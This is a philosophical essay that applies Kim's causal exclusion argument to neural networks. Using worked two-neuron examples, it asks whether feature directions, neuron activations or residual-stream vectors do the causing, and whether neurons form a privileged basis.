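# Which Level Does the Causing in a Neural Network? The Exclusion Argument Without a Privileged Neuron Basis

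## The exclusion argument applied to a neural network

In the philosophy of mind, the causal exclusion argument is meant to show that mental states cause nothing unless they are identical to physical states. Norman Malcolm gave an early version in 1968, and from the late 1980s Jaegwon Kim developed it into the form philosophers now discuss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates it with a woman who eats a peach because she wants one. Nerve signals made her arm muscles contract, and earlier activity in her nervous system was enough to produce those signals. If that chain of physical causes is complete, her desire for the peach seems to have nothing left to contribute, unless it is identical to some of that activity. Kim aimed the argument at nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend entirely on physical properties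 without being identical to them.

Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, point out that the exclusion argument applies beyond minds to any large-scale property that several different small-scale states can produce, though they allow that Kim might have resisted so broad a reading. Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, asks whether the activity on a computer's chip or the video-player program causes a video to play on the screen.

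An artificial neural network raises the same question, with the advantage that anyone who runs the network can record every number in it. Suppose a language model continues a French sentence with a French word. A natural explanation is that the model represented the text as French. But the numbers inside the model were already enough to determine the continuation, so this explanation looks redundant. Whether it is redundant depends partly on what "the numbers inside the model" refers to, and the phrase can refer to more than one thing.

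### Neurons, vectors and features

A neural network calculates in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set by training, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to each sum (replacing every negative number with zero, for instance). The resulting numbers are called activations. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, meaning one place in the list. In the strict sense, "neuron" refers only to a hidden unit to which the network applies a nonlinear function separately, and some of the lists in a modern network never go through such a function.

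Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. More generally, an activation vector is the list of all activations at one layer for one token, treated as a point in a space. With two neurons the space is a plane, and the vector (3, 1) is the point three units across and one unit up. Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the geometry is the same.

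"Across" and "up" form a basis for the plane, which means that every vector is a combination of these two directions in exactly one way. Turning both axes by the same angle gives another basis. The points stay where they were, but their coordinates change.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as "this text is in French". A feature direction is the direction in activation space along which they take the network to represent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direction for French in the two-neuron plane is (0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation vector extends in that direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add. The vector (3, 1) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Count the feature as active when this reading is above 2. Then French is active at (3, 1). It is also active at (0, 3.5), where the reading is 2.8, and inactive at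 (1, 1), where it is 1.4. Neither neuron stands for French by itself. (The cutoff is artificial, since activity comes in degrees, but it provides a yes-or-no property, which keeps the argument simple.)

Networks may also use superposition, which means representing more features than their vectors have dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a third feature's direction cannot be perpendicular to both.

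### The argument step by step

Let M be the property that the network has when its French feature is active. M is a property of the network, not of the text, so a model that represents a Catalan sentence as French has M even though the text is not French. Let P be the exact state of the network at the French feature's layer, leaving open which vocabulary we use to describe it. At a later layer, let M\* be the activity of another feature, "the next word will be French", and let P\* be the exact state of that layer.

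Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, reconstructs Kim's argument as a reduction to absurdity. With the network filled in and the background premises spelled out, it goes like this:

1. M causes M\*. (This is the assumption under attack.)
2. M\* supervenes on P\*.
3. So M can cause M\* only by causing P\*.
4. M supervenes on P, and P is sufficient to cause P\*.
5. M and P are distinct properties.
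6. M and P do not overdetermine P\*.
7. By the exclusion principle, M does not cause P\*. So M does not cause M\* either.

The French feature is therefore idle. It accompanies the process that produces the French word and makes no contribution to it.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer, where the picture cannot change unless some dots do. That minds supervene on physical states is a substantial hypothesis, which dualists deny. The French feature supervenes on the activation vector as a matter of arithmetic, because the same vector always gives the same reading if the weights, direction and cutoff are held constant. Miao shows that supervenience, stated formally, is functional dependence, so it can be treated as a function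 from lower-level states to higher-level ones. When the function sends several inputs to one output, philosophers speak of multiple realizability. The French feature is multiply realizable because (3, 1) and (0, 3.5) both map to "active".

Step 3 rests on a worry that M\* has two explanations, namely that M caused it and that P\*, which guarantees it, was present. Kim saw a tension between them. Block does not, because a nonreductive physicalist expects every higher-level property to have causes at its own level and a basis at the level below, and because the two explanations are connected, since P, on which M supervenes, produces P\*. He grants the step anyway. It is hard to dispute for a network, because the only way to activate a feature at a later layer is to change the numbers there.

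The second half of step 4, the sufficiency of P, corresponds to the causal completeness of the physical, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is weaker than saying that physical events have only physical causes, which would assume the conclusion. For the brain, the evidence for completeness is indirect and comes from conservation laws and the record of neuroscience. For a network, one can check it directly by rerunning the calculation. A transformer's attention mechanism moves information between tokens, so P has to include the state at every token so far. The final output is a set of probabilities, and the next word is usually drawn from them at random, so the effect to explain is the probabilities, not the draw.

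### Are M and P two causes or one?

M and P are distinct properties because M can be present without P. If one activation changes in its third decimal place, the network is no longer in the exact state P, but the French feature is still active, with a slightly different activation vector.

It is less clear that there are two *events*. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, point out that Kim writes "M causes M\*" as shorthand for "an instance of M causes an instance of M\*", and that the argument looks valid only because of this shorthand. Two different properties can share an instance. Without a further premise, the steps lead to the conclusion that this instance of M *is* this instance of P, which many nonreductive physicalists believe. Kim's missing premise is a theory of events on which instances of different properties are always different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri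 object that this assumes what he had to prove.

The complaint has some force for networks. On a given run there is one list of numbers, so the network's being at (3, 1) and its having a French reading above 2 can plausibly be described as one event under two descriptions. But this leaves open a question about properties, which is where Block starts. When a singer shatters a glass by shrieking the words "Peace and quiet", there is only one shriek, but the glass shatters because of the shriek's pitch and loudness, not the meaning of the words. Similarly, even if M and P share a single event, one can ask which property of that event was responsible for the French word. The exclusion argument is best read as an argument about this question.

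Step 6 concerns overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined when it has two independent causes and either would have been enough, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once. *The Exclusion Problem*, a chapter in the book *Mental Causation*, gives a two-part test for this. The effect would still have occurred if the first cause had occurred without the second, and also if the second had occurred without the first. For P\*, the first part is only vacuously true, because the state (3, 1) cannot occur without a reading of 2.6, so P cannot occur without M. The second part is false. If M had been present without P, the activation vector would have been some other vector with a high French reading, perhaps (0, 3.5), and the next layer would in general have turned it into a different exact state from P\*. So P\* is not overdetermined, and step 6 stands.

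Kim's separate argument against overdetermination is weak here. He argued that, on the overdetermination view, the mental cause would have to produce the physical effect unaided in the nearest possible world without the physical cause, so physical completeness would fail. Block replies that the mental state may have a slightly different physical basis in that world. If Cain and Abel had eaten food made of different molecules, there would still have been a strangling and a death. Block's reply is hard to resist for the French feature, because the nearest alternative to P is another vector, differing in, say, the third decimal place, and M rests on that vector too.

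### Where the exclusion principle comes in

A nonreductive physicalist can accept steps 2 to 6 and still believe that M is a cause. Only step 7 conflicts with that belief. Block rejects the exclusion principle, which he formulates as the claim that sufficient causation at one level excludes sufficient causation at another. The principle draws on a picture in which causes divide a fixed amount of work, so that if P does all of it, none is left for M. But if there are causal laws at several levels, each specifying what suffices for what, Block sees no reason why their contributions must add up to 100 per cent.

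Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's example of Brutus's killing Caesar and Brutus's murdering Caesar is also awkward for the exclusion principle. On Kim's theory of events, these look like two events that happen at the same time and share many effects. They do not overdetermine those effects, because the murder could not have happened without the killing. The principle therefore rules out one of them as a cause, which is odd. Such pairs are easy to find in networks. A vector whose French reading is 2.6 has a reading above 2 and also a reading above 1. These are different properties, and it would be strange to insist that only one of them could cause anything. Kim could answer that only some properties are the right sort to constitute their own events, but then he would have to explain which ones.

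Kim thought the exclusion principle close to trivial, "virtually an analytic truth with not much content". In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested whether people without philosophical training find it obvious. In their first experiment, 68 participants read about an invented plant that gives lizards a harmless artery condition, or about an invented rock. Some learned that all the plants consist of one kind of molecule, others that there are two kinds, each producing the condition in its own way. Participants then chose whether a particular plant had caused the condition because it was that kind of plant or because of its molecules. On Kim's view, people should favour the plant-level answer less when there are two kinds of molecule, since the plant property is then distinct from its basis. Instead they favoured it more, clearly preferring the molecular answer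 with one kind of molecule but showing no significant preference with two. The researchers report that across all three experiments people were willing to count both the higher-level and the lower-level property as causes. They grant that a view can clash with ordinary judgment and still be correct, but the exclusion principle then needs some defence other than its obviousness.

Suppose one accepts it anyway. Would it follow that M is the idle one?

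Let the effect E be the coarse fact that most of the probability for the next word goes to French words. Suppose that every state in which the French feature is active leads to E, whatever else is in the vector. (Real features are probably seldom this reliable.) Then P and M are each sufficient for E. If we start from P, the exclusion principle implies that M is not a cause of E, but if we start from M, it implies that P is not. The principle requires us to reject one of them as a cause but doesn't determine which.

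Kim saw that exclusion alone was not enough. As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri read him, he uses exclusion to show that either M or P must be rejected as a cause, and then the closure of the physical domain to show that it must be M. They consider the appeal to closure superfluous, because by then the argument has already reached a contradiction. Closure is indeed unnecessary for refuting the set of premises, but the contradiction doesn't show which premise to give up. Somebody as confident in M as Kim was in P could keep M and drop the claim that P is a cause.

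List and Menzies apply an exclusion principle from the top down in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They borrow the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things and now pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but they hold that its being red was the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. They argue similarly about a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit, which many different patterns of firing in individual neurons can encode. A French feature that leads to E whichever vector realizes it would be in the same position as the redness. Their verdict depends on the view that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. Kim need not accept that view, but their approach is coherent.

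If the effect is instead the exact later state P\*, M is not sufficient for it, because the vectors that can realize M lead to different later states. A principle that forbids only two *sufficient* causes therefore does not exclude M, a loophole that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Kim's stronger principle, which *Mental Causation and Exclusion* takes from his 2005 book, is that if an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing else at that time is a cause of it. The argument needs this version for networks, with the usual exception for genuine overdetermination. This version excludes M and keeps P because P fixes the next state and M does not, which one has to establish separately.

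### What the argument needs of a lower level

So the exclusion principle has to have help from the lower level, and it is possible to say what help.

First, the lower-level property must be distinct from the higher-level one. If being water is being H2O, then whatever H2O causes, water causes, and there is no second candidate cause to exclude. Describing a property in different words doesn't create a second property, just as giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius doesn't create a second temperature that could compete with the first as a cause.

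The lower-level description must also be closed, meaning that its state at one step fixes its state at the next, with nothing added from outside. The weights count as part of the rule that leads from one state to the next, not as part of the state. P is sufficient for P\* only if the description is closed. If it had gaps, the argument would not rule out that M fills them. The French reading alone is not closed, because a reading of 2.6 at one layer does not fix the reading at the next, which also depends on the rest of the vector. Higher-level descriptions can be closed in favourable cases, however. Miao treats it as an empirical question whether a given higher-level state determines what follows, and says that where it does not, the abstraction is broken. So closure alone will not always distinguish the lower level from the higher.

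One-way dependence then separates the two levels, because the lower must fix the higher without being fixed by it. A French reading of 2.6 does not determine the vector (3, 1), since infinitely many other vectors give the same reading. Supervenience alone does not guarantee one-way dependence, because "no difference in A without a difference in B" can hold in both directions. List and Menzies build the direction into their statement of Kim's principle, on which a sufficient cause excludes any distinct property that supervenes *on it*. If the dependence ran both ways, swapping M and P throughout would give an equally good argument that the lower-level property is idle.

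### The candidates

In the debate about minds, people usually call the lower level "the physical". Few ask which physical description is meant, but Block gives a reason to. Socrates' pain supervenes on his neurology, which supervenes on his biochemistry, which supervenes on atomic physics. If the exclusion principle implies that the pain has no causal power, it should imply the same about the neurology, and so on down. Physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level, and if there is none, the principle seems to imply that nothing causes anything. Block takes this to refute the principle, since whether cancer causes death cannot be an open question in physics. Kim's replies depend on a distinction between levels and orders of properties, but the worry also applies to computers, where engineers have deliberately built the levels one on top of another.

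For the model that continues a French sentence, there are four main candidates for P:

- Transistors. P is the pattern of voltages across the switches on the chips that run the model.
- Floating-point operations. P is a stage in a long series of additions and multiplications on numbers that the machine stores with a limited number of binary digits.
- Neuron activations. P is the list of activations, coordinate by coordinate, so that in the two-neuron example it consists of the first neuron's being at 3 and the second neuron's being at 1.
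- Residual-stream vectors. P is the position of the running vector for each token, taken as a point in its space, whatever axes one uses to write it down.

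## Three things "realizer" can mean

The exclusion argument sets a higher-level property M against the lower-level property P that realizes it, so the argument depends on what "realizes" means. Philosophers use the word for at least three relations: P may fill the causal role that defines M, M may supervene on P, or P may be something that the parts of a mechanism do when they produce M. Writers discussing the brain can easily slide between these meanings because they can point to the same patch of tissue each time. In a layer of a neural network, the three meanings can pick out different things. The two-neuron layer at (3, 1), whose reading along the French direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6, illustrates the difference.

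### Filling a role

Kim usually has functionalism in mind, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role. The stock example, which Block takes over, is dormitivity, the property of having some property that causes sleep. Two pills can both be dormitive although one contains a barbiturate and the other an antihistamine. Dormitivity is a second-order property, since having it consists in having some other property that meets a condition. The chemical property that meets the condition in a given pill is first-order, and it realizes dormitivity in that pill. (A second-order property still belongs to the pill. *Kim's Functionalism* contrasts having a quaint property, which a person can do, with being a quaint property, which only a property can do.)

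One second-order property of this kind is the French role, which a network has when it is in some state that French text brings about and that makes French words more likely to come next. In the two-neuron layer, the first-order property that fills this role is a reading above 2 along (0.6, 0.8). In a separately trained network, a reading along a different direction may fill it. The exact vector (3, 1) does not fill the role, because it was brought about by one particular sentence and French text in general doesn't bring it about. So the reading above 2, which served as M, the supposedly idle higher-level property in the exclusion argument, is a *realizer* in this first sense.

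Whether something fills a role also depends on its surroundings. *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties* (Gozzano 2008) describes a metal disk hinged inside a ring. Closing the disk stops an engine if it is fitted as the throttle valve, but lets current flow if it is wired into a circuit. Anyone can see whether the disk is closed without knowing where it is installed, but they need to know that to tell whether "closed" means "on" or "off". Similarly, anyone can compute a reading along (0.6, 0.8), but it is a French reading only because of the weights before and after the layer.

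On Kim's view, a second-order property adds no causal powers to those of its realizer. Gozzano's example is that a red thing has a primary colour by being red, and its redness gains no new effects from being a primary colour. Kim goes further and identifies the two properties. If M is the property of having the property that fills a certain role, and P fills it, then M is the property of having P, which is just P. Block thinks this can't be right as it stands, because a second-order property can't be identical with a first-order one. Having the colour of the sky, for instance, plausibly means matching the sky, whatever its colour, and that isn't the same property as being blue. He suggests that Kim really has a description in mind, "the property that causes sleep", which picks out different chemical properties in different pills. "The direction that French text activates" would then also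 be a description, picking out (0.6, 0.8) in this network and some other direction in the next. There would be no further property, common to both networks, that could be excluded.

### Bases and parts

In the second sense, a realizer is a supervenience base, as the vector (3, 1) is for the French feature. A base needn't do anything like what M does, and much of it may be irrelevant to M. For example, the layer at (3, 1) also has a reading of 1.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Changing only that reading wouldn't change how active the French feature is, but the reading is still part of the base. The definition of supervenience even allows us to add unrelated facts to the base, such as the time of day.

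A base also doesn't cause what supervenes on it. Campbell (2015) makes this point in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?* against Kim, who saw a tension between a property's having a cause and its having a base. The present microstructure of a lump of bronze can fix its colour even though an earlier state caused that colour. Similarly, the network reaches (3, 1) and the French reading of 2.6 at the same time. If P is a rival to M, it is a rival cause of what happens at the next layer.

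The third sense comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. On Carl Craver's account, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that they produce some behaviour of the whole. The parts are at a lower level than the whole, but only relative to that mechanism, and small things in general are not at a lower level than large ones. In Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and setting off that behaviour should change the part.

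Both neurons pass the test for being part of the mechanism that detects French. Raising the first neuron by 1 raises the French reading by 0.6, and feeding the network French text changes that neuron's activation. If we add a third neuron and the French direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the third neuron is part of the layer but not of the mechanism, because changing it doesn't change the reading.

The activity of a part is different from a property of the whole. Gozzano borrows Carl Gillett's example of a cut diamond, which can scratch glass because its carbon atoms hold one another in a rigid lattice. The power to scratch belongs to the diamond, not to the atoms that are bonded together. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* objects on similar grounds to the usual diagrams of realization, in which a single letter P stands below a single letter M, because the P leaves out a whole system of parts,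 with their properties and relations.

We should therefore distinguish three properties of the two-neuron layer. The first neuron's activation of 3 is a property of a part. The French reading of 2.6 is a property of the whole layer, since neither neuron has a reading along (0.6, 0.8) by itself. Subtracting the French contribution would require lowering the first neuron by 1.56 and the second by 2.08. Being at (3, 1) is also a property of the whole layer, but we specify it entirely by what the layer's parts are like. Kim calls such a property micro-based. A thing has a micro-based property if it divides completely into non-overlapping parts that each have a certain property and stand in a certain relation. Here the parts are the two neurons, their properties are being at 3 and being at 1, and the relation is their order, which determines the weights each activation is multiplied by at the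 next layer.

### One object, one level

Kim needed this vocabulary to answer critics such as Block, who said that his argument would leave no causes above fundamental physics.

Kim's answer separates orders from levels. Orders concern how one property is defined in terms of others, while levels, as Kim uses the word, concern which *objects* have the properties. A person is at one level, the person's cells are at a lower one and their molecules are lower still. Gozzano's weighing 65 kilograms, his having a certain belief and his being Italian are all at one level because they are all properties of Gozzano. A second-order property and its realizer are always at the same level because the same thing has both, and so are a supervenient property and its base. In Kim's example, Socrates is good because he is honest, generous, courageous and wise, and the same man has both the goodness and the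 four virtues.

If that is right, exclusion happens between properties of one thing, and never takes effects away from large things and gives them to small ones. The post *Mental/mental causal exclusion cases* raises the possibility of exclusion between two mental properties. Someone who can't open a door sees that a chair is in the way, and so believes both that a chair is blocking the door and that something is blocking it. One can ask which belief accounts for what the person does next.

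The French reading and the vector (3, 1) are both properties of the layer, so they can compete as causes in Kim's argument. The first neuron's activation can't compete with the reading in this way, because a neuron is a different object at a lower level. Kim's argument therefore doesn't show that individual neurons, rather than the feature, cause the network's behavior.

The layer can also do things its neurons can't. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and responds only if the sum is above 2. With only the first neuron active, the sum is 1.8, and with only the second, it is 0.8, so neither makes the unit respond. With both active, the sum is 2.6, and the unit responds. *Comments on Patrick McGivern's “Parts of Properties”* (Alward, 2004) makes the corresponding point for Kim with the mass of a large object, which has effects that none of the object's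 particles could have.

Gozzano doubts that Kim can keep the levels so separate. C-fibres are the nerve fibres philosophers traditionally use to stand for the physical basis of pain. Having firing C-fibres is a property of mine, but the firing is a property of the fibres. If supervenience held only between properties of the same object, my pain could change while the fibres kept firing as before, which is hard to believe. Gozzano concludes that supervenience must cross levels. He cites Thomas Bontly, who finds no good reason for the same-object rule and notes that Kim had earlier allowed supervenience between different objects. The exclusion principle has no same-object rule, so if my having firing C-fibres excludes my pain, the firing of the fibres should exclude it too.

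The arithmetic supports Gozzano about supervenience, since no one can change a layer's French reading without changing a neuron. But supervenience can cross levels without any individual neuron excluding the reading. Exclusion requires a *sufficient* cause, and the first neuron's being at 3 isn't sufficient for the later unit's response. The two neurons together, in their proper places, are sufficient, but it is harder to say whether that joint fact competes with the state of the layer.

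### Do the causes drain away?

Block's main reply is that Kim has changed the meaning of "level" without solving the problem. We can also define levels by families of properties, roughly one for each branch of science, and then Socrates' psychological and neurological properties are at different levels though he has both. The exclusion argument doesn't need the word "level" anyway. Kim's distinction stops causal powers from draining out of Socrates into his particles, but not out of his pain into his atomic properties. Kim more or less grants this, since he says after drawing the distinction that the problem of exclusion *within* a level remains.

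Alward is less troubled by drainage within a level. He says the properties of any one object have a lowest order, so the draining of causal powers can stop there. That is plausible for a layer if we consider only its activations, since the exact vector specifies them completely. It is less plausible if we also consider the physical machine that stores the layer, because the machine has atomic properties and whatever lies below those.

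Block's worry that there may be no bottom level has some support in physics. The Standard Model has elementary particles, but Block cites physicists who expect another theory to replace it, and the Nobel laureate Hans Dehmelt, who suggested that particles might divide without end. Block argues that causation shouldn't depend on whether there is a bottom level. He imagines a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies who claims that his clients owe no damages until physicists have settled that question.

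One might object that a mere possibility shouldn't undermine our causal beliefs. The world might have come into existence five seconds ago, complete with false memories and fossils, and we don't give up our beliefs about cancer because of that. Block answers that the five-second world is a sceptic's fantasy, while whether there is a bottom level is an open scientific question. He adds that the evidence that cancer kills would be worthless if there were no past, but just as good if matter divided forever. A more technical objection is that the lawyer's step from "each level loses out to the next" to "there is no causation" involves infinitely many levels and may be invalid. Block doesn't insist that the step is valid, but points out that the lawyer could then say the case depends on an unsettled question in logic as well as one in physics, which is no more acceptable in court.

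### Kim's answer by identity

Kim's better answer uses micro-based properties, which he thinks are identical with the arrangements of parts that make them up, as being water is identical with being H2O. Block reads him as saying that the causal power of a mental property drains into physiology and goes no further, since the physiological property is identical with a biochemical arrangement, the biochemical arrangement with an atomic one, and so on. There may be no lowest level, but none of these properties loses its causal power to the one below. According to Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, Kim made this point in his published reply to Block. His argument threatens only properties that different lower-level properties can realize, and he thinks that there are no such properties at low enough levels.

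For the layer's exact state, the identity is convincing. The layer's being at (3, 1) seems to be nothing more than its having a first neuron at 3 and a second neuron at 1. This is close to a definition, and it is all Kim needs. He doesn't have to identify a single property of the layer with two properties of two neurons, which one could object is impossible. *Kim's toppling house of cards* reports another objection, from Paul Noordhof, that the micro-properties should pre-empt the micro-based property just as a base pre-empts what supervenes on it. But if this identity holds, the list of neuron activations and the layer's position are one property, so neither can make the other causally idle.

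The French reading seems to lack this protection, because it is multiply realizable and therefore not identical with any one vector. Block calls the general problem multiple composition. Jade, for example, can be either nephrite, a calcium magnesium silicate, or jadeite, a sodium aluminium silicate. Alward points out that if being jade were identical with both being nephrite and being jadeite, then being nephrite would be identical with being jadeite, which is false.

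Kim's usual response is to split the higher-level property. He regards "nephrite or jadeite" as a property in name only, and would say that there are two properties we call by one word. He treats pain the same way. Suppose sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim says we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with a very different physiology, since the law holds for us only because of how the human brain is wired. He concludes that human pain and Martian pain are different kinds.

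Block replies with cases in which the split looks arbitrary. A diamond is a crystal and glass isn't, but both are rigid, and as long as they stay rigid they obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum. Their different structures make a difference only when they deform or break. Temperature seems to be one thing in a gas and another in a solid. Even water is a mixed case, since its molecules form rings with varying numbers of loose molecules inside. In each case, the lower-level details allow more accurate predictions. Block asks why that should mean the higher-level property has no effects, and doesn't find an answer in Kim.

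Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, takes Kim's side. He accuses Block of confusing causal laws as facts about the world with causal laws as ways of describing it. In his view, there is one causal reality, and "levels" are descriptions of it on different scales, some of them only convenient simplifications. This view fits the vector and the list of activations well, since they are two descriptions of one state, but it fits the French reading less well because the reading leaves things out. Also, the rule "If the reading is above 2, this later unit responds" holds without exception in the example, so it is not a simplification.

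Kim's reason for splitting kinds supports Block here. Human and Martian pain differ because the wiring differs. But (3, 1) and (0, 3.5) are two states of the same layer. The same weights apply to both, and the later unit responds to both for the same reason. Differences in wiring may justify separating one network's French feature from another's, but not separating (3, 1) from (0, 3.5) within a single network. Splitting would also go much further than it does with jade. In a layer with thousands of neurons, two texts will hardly ever produce exactly the same vector, so nearly every kind would have a single member, and its laws would cover only one case.

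Another difficulty is that Kim's definition allows the parts to stand in some relation but doesn't say which relations are acceptable. Suppose the relation is that 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's exceeds 2. Then the French feature's being active is itself a micro-based property, and by Kim's own account exclusion doesn't threaten it. (Gozzano argues elsewhere that mental properties in general could be micro-based.) Kim could require that a micro-based property have only one composition. But Block notes that this wouldn't settle the dispute, because we would then have to ask how many properties are micro-based in so strict a sense. In a network, the exact vector would qualify, but almost no other property of interest would.

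### Shared causal powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson defend another proposal, the subset view, for mental properties. On this view, P realizes M if M's causal powers are some but not all of P's. M is then distinct from P because it has fewer powers, but the two don't compete as causes, and M isn't idle because its powers are real. In *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*, Piccinini explains why he finds this view attractive and prints an email in which Kim rejects it.

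Kim thought this account too neat. To show that a mental property has a physical realizer in this sense, one must first show that it shares some of the physical property's powers to cause physical events, but whether mental properties can cause physical events is the very question in dispute. Alex Skiles, in a comment below the post, finds this objection a little unfair, since Shoemaker and Wilson only want to show that *if* mental properties have physical effects, widespread overdetermination doesn't follow.

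The circularity is less of a problem for a network, where one can vary the reading and the rest of the vector separately. Moving the layer from (3, 1) to (1, 2.5) changes both activations, but the French reading is still 0.6 + 2 = 2.6, and the later unit responds exactly as before. Moving it to (3, 0) lowers the reading to 1.8, and the unit stops responding. So the response depends only on the layer's French reading. The vector (3, 1) has the power to activate that unit and other powers, such as activating a unit that reads the direction (0.8, −0.6). Kim could still insist that some exact vector exercises the power on every occasion, and no experiment of this kind would refute him, but he could no longer complain that the subset was a matter of definition.

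Suppose a second direction in the same layer, (0.8, −0.6), represents formal style. Its reading is 1.8 at (3, 1) and −0.7 at (1, 2.5), although the French reading is 2.6 at both points. The French reading therefore doesn't fix the style reading, nor does the style reading fix the French one. Each has powers that the other lacks, so neither realizes the other, though the powers of each are a subset of the full vector's. The same is true of directions that lie close together. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is the direction for Romance languages in general. Its reading is 3.0 at (3, 1) and 2.3 at (1, 2.5), so it too can vary while the French reading stays the same.

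Skiles says that defenders of the subset view have told us little about when two distinct properties have the *same* power. Close directions raise this question. Suppose that a later unit multiplies both activations by 0.7. A step of length 1 along either the French or the Romance direction then raises the unit's input by 0.98. The two directions may share one power over this unit, or they may have two powers that are exactly alike. If they share one, their sets of powers overlap without either containing the other, and defenders of the subset view have no name for that relation. If they have two, we need to know why the French reading and the whole vector share a power instead of having one each, which would make them competitors again.

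Subsets do occur within a single direction, since a reading of exactly 2.6 has every power of a reading above 2. They can also occur between directions if activations can't be negative, because a first neuron above 5 then guarantees a French reading above 3, whatever the second neuron's activation. The layer's having its first neuron above 5 would then be one realizer of its having an active French feature, much as my having firing C-fibres would be one realizer of my being in pain. Only some vectors with an active French feature have this realizer, and (3, 1) does not.

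Even where the subset relation holds, it may not save every higher-level property from exclusion. Yates argues that a property does its causal work by grounding what its bearer is disposed to do, and that a functional property can't do the same work as its realizer because it *is* such a disposition. He argues that it does its work at a higher level, where the dispositions of a mechanism's parts ground those of the whole, so a mental property can help to ground what a person is disposed to do. His objection applies to the French role, which we defined by its causes and effects, but not to the reading, which we defined by geometry. On his view, one layer's disposition to register French could still help to ground the whole model's disposition to continue in French.

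Alward suggests another possible reply for Kim, who could identify the shared powers in each realizer with a separate micro-based property and so split M up again. That would be a form of reduction, but Kim told Piccinini that he considered the subset view reductionist anyway, and Piccinini didn't mind.

### Three questions to ask of a network

To ask what fills the French role is to ask which property of this particular network is caused by French text and in turn affects French output. To find out, researchers have to run experiments in which they find a direction whose reading rises with French text, then change the reading and see whether French words become more likely. The answer may be a different direction in another network, and there may be no clear answer if several directions fill the role together.

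A supervenience base for a feature is anything that, if held fixed, ensures the feature can't change. Finding one takes only arithmetic, but there are too many, since adding anything to a base gives another base. The exclusion argument needs this sense of "realizer", together with distinctness, closure and one-way dependence.

The mechanistic question is which parts of the network produce the reading and how much each contributes. In the example, the first neuron contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0.8. This answer assumes that we already know what the parts are. A hidden unit with its own nonlinear function is plausibly a part. A single entry in the residual stream has no such function, and it may be only a coordinate, like a longitude on the Earth, rather than a part of the network.

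## Whether neurons are a privileged basis

A privileged basis is one that something about the network singles out. Latitude is a useful comparison, because the Earth spins and its axis fixes the poles. This makes latitude less arbitrary than longitude, since nothing about the Earth picks out the meridian through Greenwich.

A basis can be privileged in three senses. The architecture privileges a basis if the network applies an operation to each coordinate separately. Training privileges one if it leaves activations distributed differently along the coordinate axes than along other directions. A basis can also be called privileged if it recurs across networks, so that coordinates in separately trained models respond to the same inputs. The claim that neurons are special can be true in one of these senses and false in another, and it can also vary between lists of activations in the same transformer.

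### Rotating the residual stream

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with MLP layers (short for "multilayer perceptron"), which work on each token's vector separately. Both kinds read from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights. Both write to it by multiplying their results by another matrix and adding the product. If x is the residual-stream vector, W the reading matrix, V the writing matrix and f everything the layer does in between, the layer turns x into

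x + V f(Wx).

Now choose any rotation R, and let Rᵀ (its transpose) be the reverse rotation, so that RᵀRx = x. Replace x by Rx, every reading matrix W by WRᵀ and every writing matrix V by RV. The layer now reads WRᵀRx, which equals Wx, the same as before. So f gives the same result, and the layer turns Rx into

Rx + RV f(Wx) = R(x + V f(Wx)).

A stream that enters the layer rotated therefore leaves it rotated by the same R, and the same holds for every later layer. The rotation enters through the embedding matrix, a writing matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Because the unembedding matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, is a reading matrix, the rotation cancels there and every probability for the next word stays the same. The argument also covers attention, whose f combines several tokens but still works only with products like Wx.

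Suppose the two-neuron plane is a residual stream with two entries. The rotation that turns the French direction (0.6, 0.8) onto the first axis moves the vector (3, 1) to (2.6, −1.8). A later unit that multiplied the entries by 0.6 and 0.8 now multiplies them by 1 and 0, and still gets 2.6. The French feature, which was spread over two coordinates, is now given by the first coordinate alone, and the model's outputs are the same.

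Real transformers also rescale the vector before each read, so the argument holds only if rotation is compatible with that step. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes. But one can fold the gains into the reading matrix that follows and then rotate, because multiplying a coordinate by 1.2 and then by a weight w is the same as multiplying it by 1.2w.

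An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries from every entry. This removes the vector's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm singles out one direction, though not a basis. Even this is avoidable in the usual design, where every read passes through LayerNorm. Such a network never uses the diagonal component, so one can remove it in advance from everything the layers write. The average is then already zero, and LayerNorm acts exactly like RMSNorm.

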